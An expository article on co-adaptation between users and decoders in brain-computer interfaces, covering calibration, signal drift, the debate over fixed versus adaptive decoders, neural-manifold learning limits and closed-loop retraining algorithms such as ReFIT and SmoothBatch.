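# Co-adaptation between users and decoders in brain-computer interfaces and shared autonomy

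## How a user and a decoder form one control loop

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns recorded brain activity into commands for a device such as a computer cursor, a speech synthesiser or a robotic arm. BCIs are intended mainly for people who have lost the use of their limbs or voice. A myoelectric interface does the same with the electrical activity of muscles. In both, an algorithm called the decoder converts the recorded signals into commands.

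At least a few people now use these systems in daily life. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (June 2026) describes a participant paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis who used an implanted BCI at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months. The participant spoke more than 183,000 sentences with it and kept a full-time job.

With practice, the user gradually produces signals that work better. Many decoders also change during use, because engineers program them to update from the user's recent signals. Researchers call this co-adaptation when the user and the decoder change during the same period, each in response to the other. Madduri, Burden and Orsborn (2023), in *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control*, regard the user's adaptation as inevitable, because anyone who can see what the device does will adapt to it,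 whether or not the designer planned for that.

### One cursor movement

Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, worked with T5, a clinical-trial participant who has two 96-channel electrode arrays in the part of his motor cortex that controls the hand. When a target appears on a screen, T5 attempts to move his hand as though he were pushing a joystick towards it. The arrays pick up the firing of nearby neurons, and the decoder converts the firing rates into a velocity for the cursor. The cursor usually doesn't move in quite the right direction. T5 sees the error and changes the movement he attempts, which changes the firing rates and therefore the cursor's velocity. The movement ends when the cursor has hovered over the target long enough, or when a separate decoder detects a click.

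Engineers call the arrangement between a user and a decoder a closed loop, because the user sees the result of each command and corrects it. In open-loop operation, the user makes or imagines movements without seeing the decoder's output. *Less is more* (Alcolea, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared closed-loop decoders that issue a new velocity every 50 milliseconds. At that rate, a two-second reach takes forty updates, several of them before the user has had time to react to the first.

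The signals can come from several sources, and the loop has the same structure with each. Implanted microelectrode arrays sit inside the cortex and record single neurons or small clusters of them. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses a grid on the brain's surface, where each electrode sums the activity of many thousands of neurons. Electroencephalography (EEG) records from the scalp, needs no surgery, and mostly picks up large groups of neurons that are active in synchrony. Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles, often through electrodes on the skin. Schaeffer and Aksenova (2018), in *Data-Driven Transducer Design and Identification for Internally-Paced Motor Brain Computer Interfaces*, describe the choice among the brain signals as a trade-off between invasiveness and spatial resolution. According to Wilson and colleagues, ECoG signals tend to be more stable over time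 than those from implanted arrays, but they give slower and coarser control of a cursor.

### The task fixes only a product

A little notation makes the loop easier to reason about. Let $z$ stand for the task information, meaning what the user sees and wants: where the target is, how fast it is moving, how far off the cursor is. Let $u$ stand for the recorded signals and $v$ for the cursor's velocity. The encoder, $E$, is the user's own mapping from task information to signals, and the decoder, $D$, maps signals to velocity:

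$$u = Ez, \qquad v = Du, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad v = DEz.$$

*Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024) used this form for people who followed a moving target with a cursor driven by 64 channels of EMG. There $z$ has eight entries (the target's horizontal and vertical position and velocity, and the cursor's error in each), $E$ is a 64 × 8 matrix and $D$ is a 2 × 64 matrix. Engineers know $D$ exactly because they wrote it, but a person's real control policy is unknown, noisy and probably not linear, so $E$ is the linear approximation that best fits the data.

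In one dimension, let $z$ be the velocity the user wants, and suppose the cursor should move at exactly that velocity. This requires $DE = 1$. A user with $E = 2$ and a decoder with $D = 0.5$ meet this requirement, and so do a user with $E = 0.5$ and a decoder with $D = 2$. The cursor traces the same path in both cases, so nobody watching the screen could tell the pairs apart.

More channels make the ambiguity worse. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $E$ with $ME$ and $D$ with $DM^{-1}$ leaves the product as it was. Madduri derives the corresponding condition for following a moving target. Take the part of the encoder that responds to the target itself, and split it into $F_0$, which responds to the target's position, and $F_1$, which responds to its velocity. The decoder puts out a velocity, which the computer adds up over time into a position, so the cursor follows perfectly when

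$$DF_0 = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad DF_1 = I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. In words, the target's location alone should produce no cursor movement, and a target that moves right at 3 cm per second should produce a cursor that does the same. With two screen dimensions, the condition on $F_1$ amounts to four equations. $F_1$ has 128 entries. Even with a decoder that never changes, a user could satisfy the task in an enormous number of ways.

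Task error therefore cannot show which side should change. Suppose $E = 1$ and $D = 0.8$, so the cursor moves at 80% of the speed the user wants. The user could raise $E$ to 1.25, or the decoder could raise $D$ to 1. Either change alone would remove the whole 20% shortfall. If both sides make the full change at once, the product becomes 1.25 and the cursor overshoots. This is why designers tune to the user the decoder's learning rate, which sets how much the decoder changes at each update.

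In Madduri's experiment, fourteen participants used decoders with either a high or a low effort penalty, which discourages large decoder settings. The high penalty produced smaller settings, as expected, but the improvement in tracking over a five-minute trial did not differ detectably between the two (p = 0.326). A modest difference could go undetected with only fourteen participants. Still, performance was about the same with both kinds of decoder, presumably because users compensated for the difference.

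Recording noise partly breaks the tie. If the electrodes add noise $n$ to the signal, then $v = DEz + Dn$, and a decoder of 2 puts four times as much noise into the cursor's velocity as a decoder of 0.5. The cursor is therefore steadier with the decoder of 0.5, but the user has to produce larger signals.

### Calibration and drift

A new decoder has to be fitted to its user, a process called calibration. *Implanted cortical neuroprosthetics for speech and movement restoration* describes the usual method, in which the user attempts or imagines a set of actions and the algorithm learns how the recorded activity relates to the intended action. The algorithm depends on the instructions given to the user, because they specify the intended action that the signals are matched to.

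In the protocol of Alcolea and colleagues, 48 able-bodied participants used a simulated BCI, in which a glove measured their finger joint angles and a neural network converted these into artificial firing rates. In each trial, a training cursor glided from the centre of the screen to one of four targets in 1.2 seconds, while the participant moved in time with it from a fist to a prescribed hand posture. After each block of trials, the software refitted the decoder to all the data collected so far. Participants saw only the training cursor for the first two blocks. From the third block on, they also saw the cursor that their own signals produced, so the later data came from people who were already reacting to the decoder. The procedure took seven to nine blocks, and participants repeated it at every visit.

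ReFIT, one of the decoders in that comparison, is fitted to the calibration data on the assumption that the user always wanted to move straight towards the target and stop once inside it, whatever the cursor did. Such an assumption produces an intent label, which is the system's guess at what the user meant. The decoder is then retrained as if that guess were correct. The guess is fairly safe during calibration because the experimenter chose the target, but when someone is browsing the internet, the software has to infer the target as well.

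Calibration also becomes less effective over time because of drift, which is change in the recorded signals over hours or days that the user did not intend. Wilson and colleagues list causes including movement of the electrode array, deterioration of the device, physiological changes in neurons and variation in the user's behaviour. They measured the effects of drift in 73 of T5's sessions over about five years and distinguished two forms of drift.

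In a baseline shift, a neuron's average firing rate changes while its preferred direction of movement stays the same. An uncorrected decoder then adds a constant velocity to the cursor. One to two weeks after calibration, the median added velocity had grown to about 0.79 of the velocity T5 commanded when far from a target and pushing hardest. Wilson and colleagues consider this enough to make control almost impossible. Re-estimating the average firing rates removes most of the problem.

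A change in tuning is harder to repair because the neurons' preferred directions shift. Wilson and colleagues compared decoders fitted at different times by the angle between their weights, where 0° means the same mapping up to scale and 90° means no overlap. The median angle was 41° within a session and 71° after one to two weeks. Over the same gap, the median R², the share of variance in the intended velocity that the decoder accounts for, fell from 0.39 to 0.21, even with the averages corrected. Since fits from the same session already differed by 41°, the 71° probably reflects imprecise estimation as well as real change in the brain or the implant.

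Drift also appears in live control. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* followed two people who used fixed decoders over 142 and 28 days. The shift in their neural data, measured without information about their intentions, correlated with changes in their cursor performance (r = 0.93 and r = 0.72).

In the notation above, drift appears as a change in the encoder $E$. The encoder covers everything between the intention and the recording, so an array that slips by a fraction of a millimetre alters $E$ even if the person does nothing differently. A slipped electrode and a newly learned strategy can change the decoder's input in similar ways.

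### Why recorded data predict live control poorly

Choosing the decoder that best reconstructs the intended movement from a recording often gives disappointing results. Madduri and colleagues warn that a decoder's performance on open-loop recordings need not predict its performance once the user can see the cursor and react to it. Schaeffer and Aksenova report that performance regularly drops when a decoder fitted to such recordings is used live.

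A decoder can perform differently on a recording than in live use because the recorded signal $u$ stays the same whatever velocity the decoder produces. In live use, the next signal depends on where the user sees the cursor go, so changing the decoder changes the data. A decoder with a slight, steady pull to the left is wrong at every time step on a recording, but a live user notices the pull and corrects for it. A decoder that smooths heavily may look better on a recording than it performs live, because its reconstructions are clean but the smoothing delays the cursor's response, and a user who is steering by sight overshoots. Schaeffer and Aksenova add that brain activity itself differs between people who receive feedback and people who do not, so an open-loop recording does not capture the brain activity of live use.

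*Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model* arrives at the same diagnosis and tests a remedy, which is to predict live performance with a model that includes the user. Three participants with implants controlled a cursor at different speed and smoothing settings, with targets that varied in size and distance. The model treated each user as a feedback controller who watches the cursor and corrects it, and it predicted how performance would change in data that had not been used to fit it.

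The best-performing decoder in *Less is more* shows what offline scores can miss. It selects among nine preset velocities (four directions at two speeds each, plus stop) and blends them according to their estimated probability. This discards much of the fine detail that ordinary decoders are designed to preserve, but its users hit 93% of targets, against 56%, 39% and 26% for users of three continuous decoders. A monkey with an implanted array succeeded on 61% of attempts with it and on 37% with a standard linear filter. Alcolea and colleagues attribute the gain to smoother trajectories, which may also make the interface easier to learn.

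### Who should adapt

If the task fixes only the product of $D$ and $E$, engineers must choose how to divide the work between them, and they disagree about how. Some would hold the decoder fixed and let the user learn it, arguing that practice with a stable mapping builds a lasting motor memory. Carmena (2013) lays out this argument in *Advances in Neuroprosthetic Learning and Control*. Others would have the decoder adapt to the user, which improves control within minutes and can keep pace with drift. A third group would train both, so that the decoder's updates and the user's practice support each other. Carmena himself takes this view, and *A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces* has more recently done the same. Madduri and colleagues propose treating the interaction as a game in which user and decoder each optimize an objective of their own, and choosing the decoder's settings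 so that the pair settles at a good equilibrium.

The same disagreement runs through shared autonomy, which is control in which a machine infers the user's goal and contributes actions of its own.

Much of the dispute is about whether the user has really changed and, if so, whether the change is a skill or a burden. The first question is hard to settle because estimates of $E$ come from data that $D$ helped to produce. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) shows that a user who changes and a user who stays the same can yield identical estimates. The second question arises when, for example, a user goes from $E = 0.5$ to $E = 2$ while $D$ shrinks, and so produces four times the signal for the same cursor movement. This could be a steady, well-practised habit that carries over to new tasks, or muscular effort that a different decoder would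 have made unnecessary.

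## The case for a fixed decoder and a user who learns

Supporters of a fixed decoder want people to learn a BCI as they learn any other motor skill, by practising with something that behaves the same way every day. Orsborn and Carmena (2013), in *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces*, argue that a BCI is a new control system rather than a repaired path from brain to arm. A small group of neurons drives the device directly, without the spinal cord or muscles, and the user usually gets only visual feedback. The user therefore has something to learn even if the decoder closely imitates the natural link between neurons and movement.

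The argument depends on two claims. First, the brain can learn many different mappings, including unnatural ones, so the decoder doesn't have to adapt. Second, the mapping must stay the same for long enough for a skill to consolidate, meaning it becomes a lasting memory that the user can call up at once. A user whose decoder changes every morning might control the cursor well by the afternoon but still have to relearn it the next day. With a fixed decoder $D$, the user can settle on one of the many encoders $E$ that work with it and keep using that encoder.

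Some biological evidence suggests that the brain learns to control a BCI using the same mechanisms it uses to learn movements. Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn (2023), in *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, report that performance improves after breaks in training as well as with practice. They also report that blocking plasticity in the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps animals learn movements, can prevent animals from learning to use a decoder driven by the motor cortex. Neurons that drive the cursor also come to behave differently from neurons that don't, even when they are adjacent. According to Orsborn and Carmena, the activity of neurons that don't drive the cursor becomes less strongly linked to the task late in learning, but not early. The brain seems to learn over several days which neurons control the cursor, and changing the decoder's weights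 could undo some of that learning.

### Nineteen days with one decoder

Ganguly and Carmena (2009) provided the main evidence for this position in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*. They implanted electrodes in the motor cortex of two macaques, P and R. Each monkey first moved its arm in a robotic exoskeleton to take a cursor from the centre of a 14 cm circle to one of eight targets around its edge. They used ten minutes of these movements to fit a linear decoder that predicted the shoulder and elbow angles from each neuron's firing in ten consecutive 100-millisecond bins. They then restrained the arm and let the decoder's output move the cursor. A trial failed if the cursor didn't reach the target within ten seconds.

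A fixed decoder needs the same neurons every day. The electrodes picked up about 75 to 100 neurons per session, but Ganguly and Carmena used only those whose spike shapes and firing statistics stayed constant from day to day. This left 15 neurons in Monkey P and 10 in Monkey R. They then kept the decoder weights from the first day for up to 19 days, while the monkeys practiced for roughly two hours a day.

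Both monkeys hit more targets, and hit them faster, as the days passed. Monkey P's performance levelled off after day 8. Later in training, the monkeys were accurate within the first five minutes of a session, so they weren't relearning the task each day. The cursor's path to each target varied at first, then became much the same every day, though not always straight. *Selective modulation of cortical population dynamics during neuroprosthetic skill learning*, a later analysis of monkeys P and R in this task, shows that most of the improvement came in the first 15 blocks of 150 trials.

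The neurons' tuning also stabilized. A neuron's preferred direction is the direction of movement for which it fires most, and for 14 of Monkey P's 15 neurons it did not change significantly from day 9 to day 19. Across the whole experiment, tuning became more consistent as performance improved. Ganguly and Carmena call the stable pattern a "prosthetic motor map" and regard it as the trace of a motor memory. When the researchers disconnected three neurons at random, accuracy fell by more than half, which suggests that the monkeys used nearly all of the neurons.

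Ganguly and Carmena also tested whether the decoder had to resemble natural movement. They took a new group of 41 neurons in Monkey P and randomly shuffled the weights among them, so that the decoder could no longer predict the position of the arm. The monkey still learned to use it, succeeding on 94% of trials from day 3 to day 8 and taking 2.5 seconds on average to reach a target. This is impressive evidence that the brain can learn unnatural mappings, although it comes from a single animal.

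To test the effect of changing the decoder, the researchers refitted it to a new recording of arm movements. The activity of different neurons overlaps, so a regression can divide the weights among them in several ways that predict the arm about equally well. A refitted decoder therefore had somewhat different weights even though the neurons' tuning during arm movements was stable. When the researchers switched to a refitted decoder without warning, performance dropped in both monkeys, then recovered quickly once the old decoder was restored. When they instead refitted the decoder every day and allowed sessions of one to two hours, performance was more variable and no stable map appeared during the experiment.

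This is evidence against refitting the decoder from scratch every day. Each refit used only arm movements and ignored what the monkey had learned while controlling the cursor. Smaller updates, fitted to the signals a practised user produces during closed-loop control, might disturb the skill much less, but Ganguly and Carmena didn't test them.

A skilled user can also learn a second decoder. After the 19 days, one monkey practised daily with both the old decoder and a new one, with the colour of the targets showing which was in use. By the fourth day, its success rates with the two were 97.5% and 99%. Changing the decoder thus set the monkey back for a few days but did not erase what it had learned, provided the new decoder then stayed fixed.

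### Lebedev's objections to the neural evidence

Lebedev (2017), in a commentary also titled *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, accepts that the monkeys learned to use a fixed decoder but doubts the account of what changed in their brains.

His main objection is that a neuron's apparent tuning during BCI control depends on the decoder. If a neuron's weights push the cursor right whenever it fires, the cursor will tend to move right when the neuron is active, so the neuron will appear tuned to rightward movement even if its firing is meaningless. If the neuron fires independently of the others, its preferred direction is just the vector $[a, b]$, where $a$ and $b$ are its horizontal and vertical weights.

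How, then, could tuning change while the weights stay fixed? Lebedev's answer is that the neurons may start to fire together in different ways. Let the activity of a second neuron follow that of the first, so that $N_2 = KN_1 + \text{noise}$. The first neuron's measured preferred direction becomes

$$[a_1 + Ka_2,\; b_1 + Kb_2].$$

Suppose neuron 1 pushes the cursor right, with weights $[1, 0]$, and neuron 2 pushes it up, with weights $[0, 1]$. If $K = 0$, neuron 1 appears to prefer rightward movement. If $K = 1$, its preferred direction appears to be $[1, 1]$, 45° above the horizontal. Neuron 1 might be behaving exactly as before, with only its correlation with neuron 2 changed.

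Changes in average firing could have a similar effect, because the decoder produced joint angles, and the same change in a joint angle moves the cursor differently depending on the posture of the simulated arm. Average firing changed over the experiment in eight of Monkey P's 15 neurons and six of Monkey R's ten.

Lebedev also objects to how Ganguly and Carmena measured tuning. One of their measures averaged a neuron's firing over the first two seconds of each trial. The cursor's path during those two seconds was winding early in training and much more direct later, so a change in the path could look like a change in tuning. Ganguly and Carmena anticipated this and also measured tuning against the direction the cursor actually moved during the first 200 milliseconds. Lebedev replies that this covers only two of the ten time bins the decoder used. He would have measured tuning separately for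 each bin, or used a simpler decoder with only one. He adds that the monkeys may have been pressing against the arm restraint. Ganguly and Carmena recorded muscle activity in some sessions and reported no arm movement, but they didn't publish the recordings that could rule out pressing.

The behavioural results hold despite these objections. A quirk in how tuning was measured can't make a monkey hit more targets, start the day at high accuracy or fail when someone swaps the decoder. Even pressing against the restraint would be a learned strategy, though a fully paralysed person couldn't copy it. Something in the neurons' activity must have changed, because the cursor's movements improved while the decoder's weights stayed the same.

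The case that the map is a memory is weaker. If the decoder imposes part of the tuning, the tuning will tend to stay constant when the decoder is fixed and change daily when the decoder does, whatever the brain is doing. A map that fails to settle under daily refitting is therefore poor evidence that refitting prevents a memory from forming. The monkeys' more variable performance is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on how anyone measures tuning.

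### What a user can learn in a day

Monkey P succeeded with shuffled weights, but later experiments found limits on which decoders a user can learn. These limits come from the way neurons fire together.

If two neurons share an input that makes their firing rates always rise and fall together, a decoder that moves the cursor according to the sum of those rates is easy to use, because the user can drive the shared input up or down. If the decoder uses the difference between the rates instead, the cursor won't move until the user learns to fire one neuron without the other.

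Real neurons aren't so tightly linked, but the problem remains. Suppose the shared input makes each rate vary with a standard deviation of 5 spikes per second, and each neuron also varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the two rates then has a standard deviation of about 10 spikes per second, while the difference has one of only about 1.4. Engineers could multiply the difference by seven to give the cursor the same range of movement, but they would be amplifying activity the user may be unable to control.

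Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, tested this idea with 85 to 91 recording channels in the motor cortex of two monkeys, J and L. The firing rates could in principle vary in as many independent ways as there were channels, but about ten shared patterns captured most of the variation that the channels had in common. These patterns span a space called the intrinsic manifold. In the example of two linked neurons, it would be the line along which both rates are equal.

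Each day began with a decoder that the monkey could use easily. It first converted the channels' activity into the strengths of the ten patterns, then converted those strengths into cursor velocity. The researchers next changed one of these steps. A within-manifold change altered how the patterns moved the cursor, so the monkey could regain control by using familiar patterns for different movements. An outside-manifold change altered how the channels contributed to the patterns, so the monkey had to make its neurons fire together in new ways. Monkey J had 600 trials with the altered decoder and Monkey L had 400.

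Sadtler and colleagues analysed 42 sessions with within-manifold changes to the decoder and 54 with outside-manifold changes. The monkeys regained good control after the within-manifold changes but continued to perform poorly after the outside-manifold ones. When the original decoder returned after a within-manifold change, the monkeys briefly performed badly, as people do after adapting to something new. They showed no such after-effect following an outside-manifold change, which suggests that they had learned little or nothing.

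To make the comparison fair, Sadtler and colleagues matched the two kinds of change for how much they disrupted performance at first, how far the new decoder was from the old one, and how much individual neurons would have to change their preferred directions. They also excluded sessions in which the monkey attempted fewer than 100 trials with the altered decoder. This removed nine of Monkey J's 48 outside-manifold sessions and two of its 30 within-manifold sessions. If the monkey stopped because it was making no progress, the published comparison slightly understates the difference.

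A network model helps explain why familiar patterns are easier to rearrange. In *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks*, a within-manifold change amounts to multiplying the existing patterns by a small matrix that recombines them, so the network's activity stays within the range that its connections already support.

Many encoders would work with a fixed decoder, but according to the findings, a user can learn within a few hours only those that use activity the neurons already produce.

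Golub, Sadtler and colleagues (2018) found that even familiar patterns were less flexible than they had expected. In *Learning by neural reassociation*, they analysed 48 experiments with within-manifold changes in three monkeys. They predicted the effect of all 3,628,800 ways to reassign ten patterns before choosing a decoder that looked neither too easy nor too hard. They then compared the monkeys' activity after learning with the activity that different strategies would have produced.

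The team had expected a strategy they called realignment, in which the monkeys would produce whatever activity within the manifold moved the cursor fastest with the new decoder. Golub told Quanta Magazine (2018) that this was the best the animals could do under that constraint. The monkeys instead did something closer to reassociation, in which the set of activity patterns stays the same and the animal uses each pattern for a different movement. If a pattern that once moved the cursor up now moves it right, the monkey produces that pattern to go right. But the old pattern may move the cursor slowly in its new direction.

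In one session, the monkey hit every target before the change, taking 0.88 seconds on average. Just after the change, it succeeded on only 18% of trials. At its best after learning, it hit every target again but took 1.88 seconds. Across the 48 experiments, the monkeys improved mostly by aiming better, and the cursor's speed hardly rose. Reassociation closely predicted the monkeys' errors in direction, but realignment did not. The monkeys showed a slight tendency towards realignment, so the repertoire may not be completely rigid even within a day.

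Dadarlat and colleagues report that monkeys can learn decoders that require neurons to fire together in new ways, but that this takes several days of training, during which new patterns of activity appear. This slower learning may explain how Monkey P learned the shuffled decoder. Moving weights from one neuron to another is much like an outside-manifold change, and the monkey had days to practise. This is a guess, because Ganguly and Carmena didn't estimate a manifold.

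Iwama, Zhang and Ushiba (2022) found in *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns* that scalp EEG patterns also changed in people learning to control a BCI. However, each scalp electrode picks up too many neurons at once to show whether individual cells had begun to fire together in new ways.

The time users need to develop new patterns matters a good deal when choosing a decoder. A user who has only a few hours with each decoder may only reuse old patterns, and so may be stuck with slow control. If new patterns take days to develop, that is a reason to keep the decoder fixed, and it doesn't depend on the disputed map. Engineers can also shorten the wait by choosing a decoder that already suits the patterns the user can produce.

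Learning can also change a practised user's neural activity without visibly affecting performance. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) found that after monkeys learned a new task, the neural activity they used for a familiar one had shifted towards what suited the new task, yet they performed the familiar task as well as before.

### Slow starts, drift and mappings that users never learn

The obvious objection to a fixed decoder is that learning to use it takes time. *Brain computer interface learning for systems based on electrocorticography*, a review that also covers implanted microelectrodes, notes that learning a BCI often takes considerable time and effort. Monkey P practised about two hours a day and needed about 16 hours in total before its performance levelled off. A paralysed person who wants to send a message today may reasonably prefer a decoder that adapts within minutes. Supporters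 of a fixed decoder can reply that the extra practice comes mostly at the beginning, since a skilled user is accurate from the start of each session. They can also fit the first decoder to the user's own attempted movements and then leave it unchanged, which gives the user some control on the first day.

Some users may never learn the mapping, and the brain area that supplies the signals makes a difference. Dadarlat and colleagues report that both people and animals struggle to learn certain decoders driven by the posterior parietal cortex, which helps to plan the goals of movements. They can cope if they only need to aim somewhere else, as a golfer aims to the left in a crosswind, but not if the decoder requires more. More time may not help such users, and the sensible response is to change the decoder. Success in two or three laboratory monkeys gives little idea of how many patients would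 be in this position.

Drift is a more general problem, because a fixed decoder stays useful only if its input stays much the same. Ganguly and Carmena dealt with this by using only the 10 or 15 most stable neurons they recorded, but losing three of those halved accuracy. They suggest keeping the weights of neurons that remain stable when others disappear, so that the user has less to relearn. Another option is to use the combined activity of many neurons, which Dadarlat and colleagues note is more stable than the activity of single cells.

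The two people in the previous section used a fixed decoder, and their control varied with the drift in their signals, so practice alone evidently wasn't enough to keep it stable. A patient would need the device for months or years, which is a much harder test than nineteen days with hand-picked neurons.

*Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes how T18, a man paralysed by a spinal cord injury, became a skilled typist with a decoder that engineers recalibrated every day. He attempted 30 different finger movements, which a neural network converted into keystrokes with help from a language model. His speed rose from 30–40 characters a minute to 110. The decoder had more training data as the sessions went on, but its accuracy stayed about the same, so much of the gain in speed probably came from T18's practice.

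Recalibration did different things in the two cases, so this result need not contradict what happened to the monkeys. If drift turns $E$ into $ME$, changing $D$ to $DM^{-1}$ cancels it. T18's engineers recalibrated daily to do this, and as far as he could tell, the same attempted finger movement kept producing the same letter. Ganguly and Carmena changed the decoder while the monkeys' neurons were stable, so the product $DE$ changed and the cursor responded differently to the same activity. A user's skill may therefore depend less on fixed weights than on a fixed relation between what the user attempts and what the device does. Supporters of a fixed decoder could accept recalibration that preserves this relation, as long as engineers can tell drift from learning.

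## The case for a decoder that adapts to the user

Supporters of an adaptive decoder want the software to do most of the adjusting, because many people who need a BCI would find it hard to do themselves. Some tire easily, and some have a progressive disease. *From Neurons to Conversation*, a review of speech BCIs (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026), points out that someone with a progressive disease may need a device that works quickly, whereas someone with a stable injury may have time for longer training.

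Drift strengthens the case, because the usual remedy is another calibration session, during which the user can't use the device for anything else. For this reason, Malga and Scholp (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neuroprosthetics*, regard recalibration during use as a clinical requirement.

In *Rapid calibration of an intracortical brain computer interface* (2018), participant T5 reached a target 37 seconds after calibration began, on his first day of closed-loop control. The paper suggests that people could therefore use an implant at once, "without the need for user learning", although reaching one target is much easier than writing an email.

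### One round of retraining

In closed-loop decoder adaptation, software retrains the decoder while the person is using it. The software records the user's signals and the cursor's movements, then replaces the cursor's actual velocity at each moment with its guess at the velocity the user wanted. It refits the decoder to these guesses, called intent labels, and often mixes the new settings with the old ones before using them.

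For a linear decoder, refitting means choosing the new decoder $D'$ that minimizes

$$\sum_t \lVert \hat{v}_t - D'u_t \rVert^2,$$

where $u_t$ is the recorded signal at time $t$ and $\hat{v}_t$ is the intent label. Suppose the software trusted the old decoder completely and used its output as the label, so that $\hat{v}_t = Du_t$. The best $D'$ would then be $D$ itself, and the user would gain nothing. A useful label has to contain information that the decoder's output lacks, such as where the targets are or which words are common in English.

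ReFIT gets this information from the target's position. Gilja, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2012) tested it with two monkeys in *A High-Performance Neural Prosthesis Enabled by Control Algorithm Design*. Each monkey first moved a cursor with its arm, and the researchers used the data to fit an initial decoder. The monkey then controlled the cursor with that decoder, and the researchers relabelled the new data, assuming that the monkey always wanted to move the cursor straight to the target.

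Suppose the decoder produces a velocity of $(3, 4)$ while the target is due east of the cursor. The speed is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. ReFIT keeps the speed but rotates the velocity towards the target, so the label is $(5, 0)$. In general,

$$\hat{v} = \lVert v \rVert \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert},$$

where $g$ is the vector from the cursor to the target. Signals that sent the cursor up and to the right now count as an attempt to move right. Once the cursor is on the target, the label becomes $(0, 0)$, because the monkey had to hold the cursor there for half a second to earn its reward. The rotation can correct errors in direction, but it takes the decoder's word for the speed.

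With the refitted decoder, the monkeys' performance, measured by the time they took to acquire a target, was 75–85% of their performance with their own arms and at least twice their performance with a standard decoder. Most of the gain came from better control when stopping the cursor. With the standard decoder, the cursor reached the target only a little later but often overshot, and the monkey needed several passes to settle it. The zero-velocity labels presumably helped here, and Gilja and colleagues found that they improved control even without other changes. The gain can't all be attributed to relabelling, though, because ReFIT also removes the part of the neural activity that depends on the cursor's position.

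Performance remained steady across 280 experimental days, spread over 29 months in one monkey and 16 in the other. The researchers trained a new decoder each day, so the result shows that the procedure works repeatedly but not how long one decoder lasts. Gilja, Pandarinath and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical translation of a high performance neural prosthesis*, later adapted a system developed in animals for use by two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis.

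### Deliberate detours

ReFIT's assumption fails when the user has a reason not to go straight to the target. Suppose the target is directly to the right but a barrier is in the way, so the monkey moves the cursor up at a speed of 5. The rule would change the label from $(0, 5)$ to $(5, 0)$, and the decoder would start to treat attempts to go up as attempts to go right. If this happened in a tenth of the moments when the monkey wanted to go up, the average label for that neural activity would be $(0.5, 4.5)$, which is tilted about 6° to the right. If it happened in half of them, the tilt would be 45°.

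Gilja and colleagues avoided the problem by relabelling only simple, unobstructed reaches. They then left the decoder unchanged, and it had no information about targets while the monkey was using it. One monkey could therefore steer around barriers, succeeding on 75% of trials with this decoder and 77% with its arm. The same monkey couldn't do the task at all with the standard decoder.

Detours matter more when a decoder keeps relabelling during everyday use. The straight-line rule would mislabel the user's intention when someone browsing the internet steers around a pop-up menu, pauses to read, or changes their mind halfway to a button.

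### Mixing old and new settings

ReFIT replaces the first decoder outright. SmoothBatch, an algorithm from Carmena's laboratory, makes smaller changes every one to two minutes. According to Carmena, it improves performance in a relatively short time however poor the user's initial control. It fits new settings to the latest batch of data, then blends them with the current ones:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \rho\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1 - \rho)\,\theta_{\text{batch}}.$$

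Here $\theta$ stands for the decoder's settings, and $\rho$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight each update gives to the old settings. If a setting is 1, the estimate from the latest batch is 2 and $\rho = 0.8$, the new value is 1.2. If later batches also give an estimate of 2, the setting goes to 1.36 and then 1.49.

The half-life is the time the old settings take to lose half their weight. After $n$ updates they have a weight of $\rho^n$, so with batches of length $b$ the half-life is

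$$h = b\,\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \rho}.$$

With 90-second batches, the half-life is 1.5 minutes for $\rho = 0.5$, about 4.7 minutes for $\rho = 0.8$ and about 10 minutes for $\rho = 0.9$.

Blending protects the user from bad guesses only if the errors differ from batch to batch. When the errors are independent, their variance in the blended settings settles at $(1 - \rho)/(1 + \rho)$ times their variance in a single batch. For $\rho = 0.8$ this is one ninth, so the typical error shrinks to a third. But if every batch contains the same error, blending only delays it. After ten updates with $\rho = 0.8$, the original settings have a weight of about 11%, and the blended settings contain nearly 90% of the error.

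### Working out the target afterwards

Known targets provide good labels for retraining a decoder, but they limit retraining to calibration sessions. Gürel and Mehring (2012) point out in *Unsupervised adaptation of brain machine interface decoders* that if the software knew what the user intended in daily life, nobody would need a decoder.

One solution is to wait until the user selects something. Jarosiewicz, Sarma and colleagues did this with a virtual keyboard in *Virtual typing by people with tetraplegia using a self-calibrating intracortical brain-computer interface* (2015). If the user clicks on F, the software assumes that the preceding movement was an attempt to go straight to F, so the user provides labels by typing.

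*Retrospectively supervised click decoder calibration for self-calibrating point-and-click brain–computer interfaces* extends the idea to the separate decoder that detects clicks. The software labels periods of apparent cursor movement as "non-click" and retrains the click decoder along with the movement decoder. T9, a participant with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, typed freely in 11 sessions over 29 days without stopping for a calibration task.

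A wrong selection produces a wrong label. If the user aims for F but hits D, the software labels the whole approach as an attempt to reach D. Occasional slips do little harm, but a decoder that constantly pulls left may cause the user to repeatedly hit the key to the left of the intended one. The software would then take the wrong key as the goal and learn that the pull was correct. A backspace straight afterwards would suggest that the label is wrong.

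Wilson and colleagues also note that labels from selections have no measure of confidence, and that a user who is reading or hovering over a menu may select nothing for a long time. Their alternative also uses the cursor's path. A cursor that moves steadily towards the top-left corner is evidence that the user wants something there, even without a click.

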